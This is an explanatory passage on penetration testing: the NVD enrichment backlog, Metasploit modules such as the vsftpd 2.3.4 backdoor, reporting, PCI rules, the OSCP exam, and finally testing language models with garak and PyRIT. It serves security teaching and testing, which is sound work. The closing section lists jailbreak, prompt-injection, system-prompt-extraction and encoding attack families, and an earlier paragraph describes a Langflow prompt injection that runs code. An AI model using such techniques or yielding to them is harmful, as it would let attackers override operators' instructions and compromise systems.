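All other CVEs still appear in NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, which it will do as resources allow.

The reason was the volume of CVE submissions, which grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

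NIST had a backlog that had been growing since early 2024, and it moved all backlogged entries that NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had supplied one. This avoids duplicate work but removes a second opinion on those scores, including scores from authorities that rate flaws in their own products.

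Without NVD's additions, the vsftpd record, CVE-2011-2523, would have no severity score, weakness type or CPE. A scanner that matches by CPE would find nothing, and its output would look the same as for a server with no known flaws. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact CVEs. The risk is greatest for organisations whose software the US government doesn't use, since much of that software will fall outside all three groups.

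Other parties can fill some of the gap. Numbering authorities can add scores and product names to their own records, and CISA adds details to some CVEs through its Vulnrichment project. OpenCVE shows no Vulnrichment data for the vsftpd flaw. Makers of commercial scanners can also write their own checks, as Tenable did in 2011. The results then depend more on which scanner the tester bought, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve.

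*CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and attributed the growth to AI-assisted research. The count had already passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). At its record 2025 pace, NIST could enrich at most 42 per cent of those CVEs.

In August, NIST asked for public input by 13 October on modernising NVD for an age of AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a reply by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, calls for four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. CISA has published its own plan for the CVE Program, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and record content. NVD will have less to add if numbering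 authorities write better records.

### Weaknesses that have no CVE number

Many weaknesses that testers find are not flaws in a shared product, so they never get a CVE number.

The anonymous login that Nmap found on Metasploitable 2's FTP server is an example of a misconfiguration. Anonymous login is an intentional vsftpd option, and some server owners want it.

Metasploitable 2 has an account with a weak password, `msfadmin`, which is also its username. A password built into every copy of a product is different because it affects all the product's users. One of the four flaws that CISA listed in November 2026 was a built-in password in Cisco's Expressway, and it has a CVE number.

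A flaw in a company's custom ordering site affects only that site. A scanner has no product to look up, and there is usually no public exploit, so the tester has to find the flaw by hand.

These weaknesses also have no EPSS score and are not in the KEV catalog, so a client who ranks repairs by EPSS and KEV may never get to the `msfadmin` account, even though guessing its password gives an attacker full control of the machine, as the backdoor does.

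## Confirming a weakness with a Metasploit module

The database searches have given the tester a likely flaw, CVE-2011-2523, but the banner can't confirm it because clean and backdoored copies of vsftpd 2.3.4 show the same one. The surest remote test is to try the backdoor, and Metasploit has had a module for that since July 2011.

### Interchangeable parts

A stand-alone exploit script usually has its own way of taking the target's address and does one fixed thing when it works. A tester who wants a different result has to rewrite it. Metasploit divides the work among several types of module that share the same commands and options:

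- An exploit module uses a flaw to deliver a payload.
- A payload often opens a shell on the target, where the tester can type commands.
- An auxiliary module has no payload. Rapid7's *Glossary* gives scanners as one example.
- A post module works on a machine that the tester has already entered, to gain more rights or collect data.

The vsftpd module is short because it relies mostly on shared code. A 2024 copy on Code Climate defines only one option of its own, the port number, which defaults to 21.

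Improving one part can also benefit the others. In 2025 the developers extended a family of Linux payloads to seven more processor types, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up*, and any exploit that accepts those payloads can now use them on the added processors. Not every exploit accepts every payload, though. The 2024 copy of the vsftpd module accepted only one narrow kind, and a contributor widened the choice in February 2026, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/27/2026* (2026).

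### From hobby to company product

HD Moore wrote the first version of Metasploit in Perl, and its developers later rewrote it in Ruby. Moore told GCN that it began as "more of a political thing than anything else". In 2003, attackers had working exploits that defenders mostly lacked, and he wanted defenders to have them too.

By 2009 the volunteers could not keep up. That October, Rapid7 announced its purchase of the project in *Metasploit Rising*, where Moore wrote that a few people processed nearly all submissions in their free time. Almost a year had passed since the last stable release. Rapid7 gave Moore and a second developer full-time jobs on Metasploit, planned to hire a quality-assurance engineer, and promised to keep the project open source.

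Within a year of that, the number of exploit modules had almost doubled and monthly users had risen from about 22,000 to 120,000, Moore told Help Net Security in *Past, present and future of Metasploit*. He counted users by the network addresses that fetched updates, which is better evidence of use than downloads.

Metasploit had about 900 exploit modules in 2012. *Weaponized Vulnerabilities Deserve a Seat at The Prioritization Table* (Garrity, 2024) linked 665 modules, 26 per cent of the total, to flaws with evidence of attacks. That implies about 2,600 modules in 2024, though the total may include types other than exploits. The project added 139 modules of all types in 2025.

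### The record for the vsftpd backdoor

A module begins with descriptive fields, which a tester can read without running anything. The 2024 copy of the vsftpd module has these:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | VSFTPD v2.3.4 Backdoor Command Execution | The product, version and type of flaw |
| Rank | Excellent | The exploit should never crash the service |
| Disclosure date | 3 July 2011 | When the flaw became public |
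| References | OSVDB 73573 and two web pages | Where to read about the flaw |
| Platform | Unix | The kind of system it works on |
| Targets | Automatic | The tester doesn't have to choose a version |
| Privileged | True | Success gives administrator rights |
| Notes | None | Stability, reliability and side effects |

The module's references include no CVE or Exploit-DB number, although the CVE record had been public for almost five years. The only database number is from OSVDB, which has closed, according to Rapid7's *The Modules Page*. A tester who searched the references for CVE-2011-2523 would have missed this module, but a search for "vsftpd" would have found it.

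Tenable's record of the Nessus check has a field called "Exploitable With", which gives the Metasploit module's name. Nmap's page for its backdoor script links to the module's source code. Other toolmakers are therefore using Metasploit's names to identify an exploit, which is a sign that Metasploit has become a de facto standard.

Only the free-text description gives dates for the backdoor. The first version, which Packet Storm preserves, places the backdoor in the download "sometime before July 3rd 2011". The 2024 text narrows this to between 30 June and 1 July. People on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2011) were using copies on other servers to work out when the backdoor was added. One backdoored copy, on a server in Namibia, had a file date of 15 February 2011, so an owner could not rule out the backdoor from the file date alone.

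**Ranks.** Since version 3.3.3, in December 2009, testers have been able to search by rank and block exploits below a chosen one, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009). Metasploit's documentation defines seven:

| Rank | Definition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service |
| Great | Detects the right target itself, or checks the version before choosing a memory address |
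| Good | Doesn't detect the target, but has a default that suits the most common setup |
| Normal | Reliable, but only for a specific, less common version |
| Average | Generally unreliable or difficult, but works at least half the time on common platforms |
| Low | Works less than half the time on common platforms |
| Manual | Works 15 per cent of the time or less, or needs special setup by the user |

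The scale combines the risk that an exploit will do damage with the chance that it will work, but the definition of "excellent" covers only the risk of damage. The vsftpd module is ranked "excellent" even though it can't work on a clean copy of version 2.3.4.

New Metasploit modules must have a notes field that describes their stability, side effects and reliability, according to Metasploit's *Definition of Module Reliability Side Effects and Stability*. The stability values range from `CRASH_SAFE` to `CRASH_OS_DOWN`, which means the whole machine may crash and stay down. The side effects include files left on the disk, changed settings, traces in logs and locked user accounts. The reliability values distinguish, for example, a module that should work every time from one that may fail on the first attempt.

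### Checks and exploits

Many modules also have a check, which looks for the flaw without opening a session on the target. Rapid7 (2014) redefined the possible results and adjusted hundreds of modules so that users could rely on them more. By default, modules that use Metasploit's AutoCheck feature run the check first and then decide whether to go ahead. Metasploit's guide for module authors gives these rules:

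| Result | What the check found | Does the exploit then run? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | It used the flaw and got hard evidence, such as the output of a command | Yes |
| Appears | Indirect signs, such as a version number in a banner | Yes |
| Detected | The service is there, but its condition is unclear | Yes |
| Safe | It could not trigger the flaw, or could not even find the service | No |
| Unknown | Too little information, for example after a timeout | No |
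| Unsupported | The module has no check | No |

"Safe" is a misleading name because the check can return it merely for not finding the service. A tester should find out why the check returned "Safe" before copying the word into a report. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 04/25/2026* (2026), developers have been adding reasons to the results of many modules, which makes this easier.

An "appears" result can also be weak evidence. The 2024 copy of the vsftpd module had no check, and the February 2026 update added one. In an anonymous console log from May 2026 on pastein.ru, the check reported that the target "appears to be vulnerable" because of its banner, and the exploit then opened a session. Checking the banner adds nothing to what Nmap had already found. Nmap's backdoor script gives better evidence because it tries the backdoor itself.

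In February 2021, Rapid7 also added the checks to its vulnerability scanners InsightVM and Nexpose, initially as a beta feature for Linux. Rapid7's *Vulnerability Scanning with the Metasploit Remote Check Service Beta Release* (2021) says that the scanners request only safe checks and never run exploits. A company can therefore have Metasploit findings in its scan results even if nobody there has opened the program.

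On a live system, the tester must weigh better evidence against the risk of an outage. A "vulnerable" result is usually enough for the report, because the check has already used the flaw. After an "appears" result, the tester can log in and compare package versions, agree on a time with the client to run the exploit, or report the finding as unconfirmed. The module's rank and stability notes help the tester choose. Rapid7 (2012) considered "excellent" and "great" exploits safe for production systems and advised against using "good" ones there.

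That advice seems to put too much trust in the "great" rank, whose definition doesn't mention crashes. Some of these exploits choose a memory address based on the version they detect, and a wrong address can crash the service. Version strings are sometimes wrong, as with the AIX server that Nmap identified as HP-UX. For a machine that the client can't do without, the stability note is a better guide than the rank.

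### Who decides what goes in

Anybody can submit a module. Metasploit's core developers review it and decide whether to add it to the official version. Rapid7 (2012) said that its researchers tested and ranked each exploit, then released it to the community for further review because no test lab can reproduce every system.

Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* set out what reviewers look for, and allow exceptions:

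- An exploit should give the tester a shell.
- It should work with little configuration.
- Its list of targets should include only systems on which the author has tested it.
- Attacks on web applications should be limited to popular, widely installed products.

These rules make sense for a shared collection, but they exclude many attacks. Under the guidelines, most web application attacks are "generally uninteresting" unless they reliably give a shell or leak useful information. A module that made private Facebook profiles public would not qualify, because Facebook has only one installation. A module for a flaw in a company's custom ordering site would not qualify for the same reason, however much damage the flaw could do.

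Within these limits, contributors write the modules that interest them. In 2025 there were 66 contributors, 41 of them new. For newcomers who need an idea, Metasploit's contribution guide recommends verified Exploit-DB entries that have no module yet and come with a copy of the vulnerable software, which lets the author test the module at home. This advice also carries Exploit-DB's bias towards easy flaws over to Metasploit, and favours software that anyone can download over expensive or specialised products.

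### What the modules cover

Metasploit covers a very small share of known flaws. If each of its roughly 2,600 modules covered a different CVE, they would cover less than 1 per cent of the 318,000 that EPSS scores. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, found that 2 per cent of the past decade's vulnerabilities had been "weaponized", a category that includes every flaw with a Metasploit module and those exploited by malware and commercial attack tools. By comparison, studies found public exploit code of some kind for 4 to 23 per cent of CVEs.

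The gap is growing. Metasploit added 139 modules in 2025, one for every 300 CVEs that NIST enriched that year, and some of those modules were for older flaws or had no connection to a CVE.

But the flaws that Metasploit does cover are much more likely than average to interest attackers. Garrity found evidence of attacks for 26 per cent of modules, while Cyentia found it for 2 per cent of all CVEs. Garrity's share was 56 per cent for modules covering flaws with CVE numbers from 2020 to 2024, and 19 per cent for those covering older flaws. Garrity suspects that attackers used more of the older flaws than that, but that less evidence survives.

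It is harder to say whether the modules follow attacks or help cause them. Moore told GCN in 2012 that almost all of Metasploit's exploits had first appeared in real attacks. In Garrity's data, 443 of the 665 modules already existed on the date of the recorded evidence of an attack. Without better dates, that makes "almost all" hard to accept for the whole collection, though it doesn't refute Moore, because people often record an attack long after it happens.

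Recent Metasploit modules mostly target business software reachable over a network. The February 2026 release had exploits for BeyondTrust's remote-access products, Grandstream office phones and Ollama, a program for running language models. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026), from August, lists exploits for products from Check Point and Tenable, and for Flowise and Langflow, two programs for building AI applications. An earlier Langflow module, from April, uses a prompt injection flaw, CVE-2026-27966, to run code on the server. The flaw suits Metasploit because, unlike most prompt injections, it gives the attacker control of a machine.

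Metasploit also covers some weaknesses that are not listed in CVE. Its password-guessing modules could find the `msfadmin` account on Metasploitable 2. In 2025 contributors added support for three kinds of misconfigured certificate template in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. These misconfigurations can let an ordinary user gain control of other accounts.

### When a module fails

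Most flaws have no Metasploit module. A tester can adapt an exploit from elsewhere, write one, or report the flaw as unconfirmed. Automated tests leave these flaws out. Rapid7's *Using Exploits* explains that Metasploit Pro, the commercial version, builds its attack plan by matching open ports, imported vulnerabilities and details of the target with the available modules.

Modules can also fail on hosts that have the flaw. The 2024 copy of the vsftpd module shows several ways this can happen:

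- The server accepts only anonymous logins, so the module can't reach the backdoor. It prints a message to that effect. The backdoored program is still installed, and would become reachable if the owner allowed ordinary accounts.
- A firewall blocks port 6200, where the backdoor opens its shell. The module then stops without an explanation. It does the same on a clean server, so the tester can't distinguish the two from the output, and an attacker inside the firewall might still get in.
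- The server's reply differs from what the module expects. The module reports this and gives up.

The February 2026 update improved the messages, but a firewall can still block the test. If AutoCheck's check times out, the exploit doesn't run, and a tester may misread the output and record a failed attack when the flaw was never tested. A careful report would state that the exploit failed, where in the network it was launched from and what message appeared, without calling the host safe.

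The third kind of failure is a crash. The stability values distinguish services that restart by themselves from those that stay down until somebody repairs them. A crash may suggest the flaw is present, but it gives the tester no access to demonstrate and causes an outage for the client. According to Metasploit's guide, a check should not crash a machine to prove a flaw.

### Why defenders value a confirmed finding

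A successful exploit can settle whether a machine is vulnerable when a version number can't. Ubuntu lists its vsftpd packages as unaffected by the backdoor in all five releases it assessed. Metasploitable 2 runs Ubuntu but has the backdoor, because its makers didn't use Ubuntu's package. An administrator who relied on Ubuntu's list would wrongly dismiss a report of the backdoor, but could hardly dispute it after a tester had used it to open a session on the machine.

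The same module can test the repair. After attackers began using an unpatched flaw in Java in August 2012, Metasploit's developers wrote an exploit for it. When Oracle released a patch, the developers confirmed that it worked by running the exploit against the patched version. A client can check repairs to its own machines the same way after a penetration test, as long as nothing else has changed that would make the exploit fail.

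But confirmation can distort priorities. Metasploit automatically records a vulnerability when an exploit module opens a session, so flaws with working modules enter the tester's database as proven. A more serious flaw without a module may be reported only as possible, and a client who fixes confirmed findings first will leave it until later. To prevent this, the tester can note why each unconfirmed finding was not confirmed: no exploit was available, the exploit failed, or the tester chose not to risk running it.

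## Reports, audits and exams built around the tools

At the end of the test, the tester has Nmap's record for port 21, a CVE number and an open Metasploit session. The client usually sees only the report, much of which the tester can copy from the tools' output.

### Writing up the vsftpd backdoor

Suppose Metasploitable 2 were a client's file server. The finding below mostly follows the outline in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle card payments. NIST also recommends giving a root cause and a remedy for each finding.

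| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Title | VSFTPD v2.3.4 Backdoor Command Execution | The Metasploit module's name |
| Target | The server's address, TCP port 21 | Nmap |
| References | CVE-2011-2523, CWE-78 | The CVE List and NVD |
| Severity | 9.8, critical | NVD |
| Description | Copies downloaded from 30 June to 3 July 2011 contain a backdoor that opens a command shell on port 6200 | Red Hat's CVE record |
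| Evidence | The Nmap record, and a session in which the `id` command returned `uid=0(root)`, the administrator account | Nmap and Metasploit |
| Consequences | Which files an intruder could read, and which other machines the server can reach | The tester |
| Root cause | Somebody installed a download without checking it, instead of using the distributor's package | The tester, after asking the client |
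| Remedy | Take the server offline, look for signs of earlier intruders, and rebuild it with the distributor's package | The tester |

A program could fill in the first six rows without knowing the client. The last three require that knowledge and matter most for what the client does next. An automatically generated remedy would probably be to upgrade vsftpd, which would remove the backdoor but leave anything an earlier intruder had installed through it. The root cause matters beyond this server because whoever installed the download may have installed it elsewhere too.

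Testers can easily copy a scanner's severity score into a report, but the score may not fit the client. NIST advises testers to set the risk level themselves instead of accepting the scanner's. It gives the example of an FTP server, which a scanner might rate as a moderate risk because FTP sends passwords unencrypted. If the server offers only anonymous downloads, nobody sends it a password, and the real risk may be much lower. Scanners also use different scales, some with three levels and some with five, so a client can't compare reports from different scanners by counting the "high" findings.

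The finding for the weak `msfadmin` password would look less detailed, because it has no CVE number or NVD score. The PCI Security Standards Council advises testers who create their own score to show their reasoning, which takes more work than copying a score from the NVD.

NIST recommends keeping a log as evidence, with at least the date and time, the tester's name, the addresses of the testing and target machines, the tool and the exact command. The command lets another tester repeat the test after the repair. NIST also warns that two scanners can produce the same false positives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, two scanners that look up vsftpd's banner in NVD would both report a clean copy as backdoored.

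### What the written methods leave open

NIST's guide names Nmap and Metasploit in an appendix on BackTrack, a free collection of more than 300 security tools that testers ran from a disc. The appendix lists Nmap under four kinds of work, including network discovery and penetration testing, and lists Metasploit under two. NIST adds that naming a product does not mean endorsing it.

The *Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) came from testers fed up with the lack of guidance, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit and PTES* (2011). It divides a test into seven phases, from talks with the client to the report, but gives no technical instructions. Those are in separate technical guidelines, and the PTES table of contents lists "Tools Required" as their first section. OWASP's *Penetration testing methodologies* notes that the guidelines recommend particular tools and explain how to use them.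 These tools include Nmap and Metasploit.

In 2011 Brandon Perry, a Metasploit contributor, matched PTES to Metasploit's modules and functions. Rapid7 welcomed the result because it helped make the guidance "actionable". It probably did help, but a tester who works from such a list will find the parts of PTES that Metasploit covers easiest to do.

The PCI Security Standards Council declines to prescribe tools because every environment needs its own approach. Its guidance mentions Nmap as an example of a testing method and again as a source of evidence, but doesn't mention Metasploit in either place. However, one of the council's case studies, a test of an online clothes retailer, includes a finding called "Apache Tomcat Manager Application Deployer Authenticated Code Execution". This is the exact name of a Metasploit module, so the title seems to have come from the tool.

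A good reason to keep tools out of a standard is that they change faster than the document. NIST still lists the September 2008 text of its guide as the final version, and the appendix describes BackTrack 3. OffSec replaced BackTrack with Kali Linux in 2013. Reference lists go out of date too. The PCI Security Standards Council's revised *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) still suggests citing OSVDB numbers, although that database shut down in 2016.

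The drawback is that somebody still has to choose the ports, the list of flaws and the exploits, and the tool's defaults are the easiest choice. Making the written method compulsory doesn't change this. NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, and other organisations may use it voluntarily, but the University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* makes both that guide and the PCI guidance binding on tests of its systems. A tester could comply with both documents and still leave Nmap's port list unchanged.

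### Scans and tests in the card-payment rules

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. It requires both vulnerability scans and penetration tests. The PCI Security Standards Council admitted in 2015 that the industry still confused the two, and set out the differences:

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test |
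|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find, rank and report flaws | Find ways to use flaws to get past security |
| Frequency | At least every three months, and after significant changes | At least once a year, and after significant changes |
| Method | Automated tools, with manual checks of what they find | Manual work, which may include automated tools |
| Report | Risks from known flaws, ranked by CVSS score | Each flaw, with how and how far an attacker could use it |
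| Duration | Seconds or minutes per machine | Days or weeks |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if it is locked, and a penetration test to trying to pick the lock.

Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains that a company passes a scan from the internet only when it has fixed every flaw with a CVSS score above 3.9. A company with the vsftpd backdoor, which scores 9.8, would fail. The severity score an analyst gives a flaw can therefore decide the result of an audit.

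A serious problem can also get a low score. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a web application that reveals login details when a tester manipulates an error message. A scan had not flagged the problem because its CVSS base score was too low, but the council recommends including it in the penetration test report.

The council says that neither running an automated tool nor merely listing vulnerabilities satisfies the requirement for a penetration test. The guidance on the current requirement, which SECURITM's *Requirement 11.4* reproduces, describes penetration testing as "a highly manual process".

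Even so, the PCI Security Standards Council considers automated tools the logical first step on a network because most network protocols are well defined. If a company's own software is in scope, such as a custom ordering site, the council requires the tester to examine the application itself. For bought web applications, such as webmail, the tester usually only needs to check that the company has configured and updated them properly, since the company isn't responsible for the source code.

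This division covers flaws in custom software that have no CVE number or Metasploit module. But for bought software, the tester will depend mostly on version numbers and CVE records, and is unlikely to find an unreported flaw.

The council also provides a checklist for judging a report. Among other things, the reader checks whether the tester has:

- listed the open ports, and said whether the scan came from inside or outside the network
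- described both the automated and the manual testing
- recorded problems such as dropped packets
- tried to exploit the flaws and explained the risk from each

Gillam (2015) writes in *Practical Pentest Advice from PCI* that the checklist could become a "de facto report quality standard". It is a useful minimum, but it has no question about which ports the tester scanned, so a report based on Nmap's default ports could satisfy every item.

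### What scanners missed in experiments

The difference between a scan and a test would matter less if scanners found nearly everything. Two older experiments suggest that they don't.

In 2010 Adam Doupé, Marco Cova and Giovanni Vigna tested eleven web scanners, free and commercial, on WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site they had built with 16 known vulnerabilities. Every scanner missed the same eight, and the more expensive scanners did not reliably perform better. One of the eight was a mistake in the shop's rules that let customers use the same discount coupon repeatedly. A scanner that looks for technical errors cannot detect this because it has no information about how often the shop should accept a coupon. The scanners also had trouble reaching some parts of the site, such as pages that a user reaches only after several steps, and could not test those parts.

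In 2011, Hannes Holm and colleagues tested seven network scanners on 28 machines with various operating systems and services, running each scanner both with and without login details. No scanner found every vulnerability. Results were better with login details, and better on Windows than on Linux. In a follow-up the next year, Holm found that the scanners that detected more flaws also tended to raise more false alarms, so somebody still has to check the results of a more sensitive scanner.

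The scanners in these experiments are long out of date, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The samples were also small (one website and 28 machines), and the researchers chose the flaws. But two of the causes still apply. A scanner that works from a list of known flaws can't report one that isn't on the list, and a scan without a login has to rely on the information a service exposes.

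### Learning on the same tools

A beginner can assemble a complete training kit for free. Kali Linux comes with Nmap and Metasploit installed, OffSec publishes the online course Metasploit Unleashed, and Rapid7 offers Metasploitable 2 as a machine to attack. Students who learn this way are likely to use the same tools at work because they already know them.

The kit also makes the tools look more effective than they are. The student's attack on the practice machine's vsftpd backdoor works because Metasploit has a module for it, but most known flaws have no module.

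OffSec's paid course is called *Penetration Testing with Kali Linux* (SpecterOps, *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP*, 2025). It includes a module on Metasploit and leads to the OSCP+ exam, in which candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines and need 70 out of 100 points to pass. OffSec requires candidates to connect from Kali and offers no connection help to anyone who uses another system.

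The one-machine limit on Metasploit is stricter than it sounds. OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020), last updated in August 2026, sets these conditions:

- The limit covers exploit, auxiliary and post modules, and even a module's check counts as use.
- The choice of machine is final. A candidate whose attack fails can't try Metasploit on another one.
- Candidates can't use Metasploit to move from one machine to the next, because that would involve a second target.
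- They may use two parts of Metasploit on every machine: msfvenom, which generates payloads, and the handler that receives their connections. Meterpreter, Metasploit's most capable payload, remains limited to one machine.

No machine is worth more than 20 points, so a candidate has to earn at least 50 of the 70 points without Metasploit's modules. OffSec says the exam is meant to measure skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, "not in automating the process". OffSec also bans AI chatbots, but lists them as a form of outside help. It allows the free version of Metasploit in another of its exams, so the limit is not a general objection to the tool.

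The line between skill and automation is hard to draw. Candidates may use Nmap and its scripts on every machine, so they could apparently run its vsftpd script, which tries the backdoor, on all six, but Metasploit's check, which only reads the banner, on just one. OffSec also bans features of permitted tools that do the work of a forbidden one. It won't comment on individual tools beyond what the guide says, so candidates have to judge such cases themselves.

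The exam limits the use of Metasploit, but it rewards much the same kind of flaw that Metasploit's reviewers prefer. Candidates prove each success by displaying a file from an interactive shell on the target, and they need administrator rights for full points. A flaw that exposed every customer record without giving a shell would earn no points. The shell requirement makes marking simple and fair, but it may lead new testers to undervalue flaws that leak data or let someone cheat an ordering system.

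Candidates must also write a report, for which OffSec provides templates. The steps must be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat them, and poor documentation can reduce a candidate's score for a machine to zero. If a candidate used an unmodified public exploit, the report should link to the code instead of including it. This is good practice for professional work, where a link to an Exploit-DB entry lets the client see exactly what the tester ran.

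The PCI Security Standards Council lists the OSCP first among its examples of common certifications for penetration testers. It doesn't endorse any of them and advises buyers to look at experience as well. Still, a company that uses the list to hire a tester for a card-payment audit may well get someone who trained on Kali and Metasploit.

### Whether buyers need a common standard

In *The simulated security assessment ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) drew on 54 interviews with testing companies, clients and the bodies that coordinate the industry to examine whether penetration testing should be standardised. They found that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services, and that the main failures occurred when the two sides agreed on what the client was buying and when the tester reported the results. They concluded that standards might help, though not by prescribing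 how to carry out the technical work, as people usually assume.

A client who compares two quotes may not know whether both companies are offering the same work, partly because the services go by different names. The market survey in *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, lists "vulnerability assessments", "IT Health Checks" and "red team exercises" among the labels in use.

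The study therefore recommended standardising what happens before and after the technical test, but advised against a standard for the testing itself. That advice is more persuasive than it would be from testers who wanted to protect their freedom, because McGarr worked for the British Standards Institution, which publishes standards. The interviews are better evidence of what people in the industry complained about than of how often those problems occurred, because the researchers did not compare different companies' reports on the same system.

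Some official bodies have since tried to make reports more uniform. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) sets out the structure and contents of reports for one of its testing schemes for financial companies, and includes a template. A common template makes it easier to see what is missing from a report, but readers still can't tell from it whether the tester was thorough enough.

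Some of the sharpest complaints came from testing companies. According to Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards report highlight*, they were frustrated by competitors who offered "vulnerability assessments badged as penetration tests". They had a commercial reason to complain, since a relabelled scan undercuts the price of manual work. But the practice also harms buyers, because a company that pays for a penetration test and receives a scan may wrongly believe that somebody has looked for combinations of flaws and for mistakes in its own software.

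NCC Group, which sells security testing, defends relying on tools. It argues that no serious professional would recommend purely manual testing for a large assessment, and that very few organisations need it or can afford it. It also says automated analysis is sometimes as precise as a person's. For a small business, the alternative to a cheap scan may be no test at all. Nmap, the CVE List and Metasploit give even an inexperienced tester a baseline that thousands of others have used and corrected, and their results mean much the same whichever company uses them.

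That is a good argument for selling scans to small businesses, but not for calling them penetration tests. The buyer can usually tell the difference from the findings. If every finding has a CVE number and a copied score, but none explains the consequences for the buyer's business or describes an attempt to exploit the flaw, the tester probably delivered a scan.

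## Testing a language model with garak and PyRIT

garak works mostly like a vulnerability scanner: it has a built-in list of weaknesses and tries them on any language model. PyRIT began as a set of parts from which experts could build their own attacks. It has since gained a scanner with ready-made tests, some of them taken from garak, while garak has gained attacks that adapt to the target. The two tools therefore overlap more than they used to, but their defaults still differ a great deal.

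### A garak run, step by step

A tester starts garak from the command line. This example, adapted from NVIDIA's project page, tries one family of attacks on an OpenAI model:

```
garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --spec probes.encoding
```

The first two options choose the target and the third limits the test to certain probes. The run then goes through these steps:

1. A generator connects garak to the target, which can be a model on the tester's own computer, a commercial model reached over the internet, or a finished application.
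2. A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls each try an attempt, and the generator adds the target's answers to the attempt's record.
3. If the tester has chosen any buffs, they alter the prompts on the way out.
4. Detectors examine the answers for signs of the failure.
5. garak turns the detectors' results into scores and writes the report.

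A sixth component, the harness, runs the whole process and matches detectors to probes. The documentation calls the scoring component in step five an "evaluator", which can confuse readers because the detector is the component that evaluates each answer.

The choice of target affects the results, much as where an Nmap scan is run from affects what it finds. An application adds instructions, filters and tools to the model inside it. The filters may block attacks that work on the bare model, and the tools may make new attacks possible. A test of `gpt-5-nano` is therefore weak evidence about a bank's help desk that uses the model. A report should state whether the tester connected to the model or to the application.

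Derczynski and colleagues compare buffs to fuzzing, an older way of testing software by feeding it altered input. Their paper lists buffs that put a prompt into lower case, paraphrase it, translate it into another language and back, or encode it in Base64, which rewrites data as ordinary letters, digits and symbols. A buff can return several variants of each prompt, which can make a run much longer.

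The default harness, `probewise`, runs each probe with the detectors recommended for it, a primary one and sometimes others. According to garak's *Managing it*, the main alternative is `pxd`, which runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector. The difference matters when an attack causes an unexpected failure. If a prompt meant to extract private data makes the model produce an insult, `probewise` will probably miss the insult, because the probe's author didn't recommend a detector for insults.

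### What garak tests by default

garak's collection has active and inactive probes. Unless the tester uses `--spec`, garak runs all the active ones and none of the inactive ones, so the default scope is smaller than the headline figure of more than 190 probes. The command `garak --list_probes` marks the inactive probes with a sleeping symbol. To run one, the tester has to ask for it.

NVIDIA's page for version 0.18.0, the current one in early December 2026, sorts the main families into seven groups:

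| Group | Families | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | `dan`, `grandma`, `phrasing`, `fitd`, `tap`, `goat` | Whether the model gives in to a role-play, a reworded request, a series of growing requests, or prompts that another model writes and improves |
| Prompt injection | `promptinject`, `latentinjection`, `encoding` | Whether the model follows instructions that an attacker adds openly, hides in a document or writes in code |
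| Data leakage | `leakreplay`, `divergence`, `propile`, `sysprompt_extraction` | Whether the model reveals its training data, personal details or the operator's hidden instructions |
| Harmful content | `realtoxicityprompts`, `lmrc`, `donotanswer`, `malwaregen` | Whether the model produces abuse or malware, or answers questions it should decline |
| Misinformation | `misleading`, `snowball`, `packagehallucination` | Whether the model supports false claims, answers questions too hard for it, or recommends software that doesn't exist |
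| Attacks on other systems | `web_injection`, `exploitation`, `ansiescape` | Whether the model's output could attack a browser, a database or a terminal that receives it |
| Agents, images and sound | `agent_breaker`, `visual_jailbreak`, `audio` | Whether attacks work through an agent's tools, a picture or a recording |

Some of these failures can happen without an attacker in the conversation. A programmer may ask an ordinary question and get the name of a software package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has guessed the name and registered it, a programmer who installs the package gets the attacker's code. The `packagehallucination` probes look for such invented names.

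The groups also differ in how much the operator's policy determines whether a failure matters. Hardly any operator wants a chatbot whose answers attack the user's browser, but an antivirus company may accept `malwaregen` failures, and garak tests for both in the same way.

Many probes are static and send prepared prompts in order. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan can make an audit "brittle" and covers only a limited part of what people could type, so garak also includes adaptive probes. The `atkgen` family uses an attacking model trained on conversations that had led to failures. This model writes each new message in response to the target's answers. For targets that recognise the prepared prompts, garak can also create new attack text with two published methods, GCG and AutoDAN.

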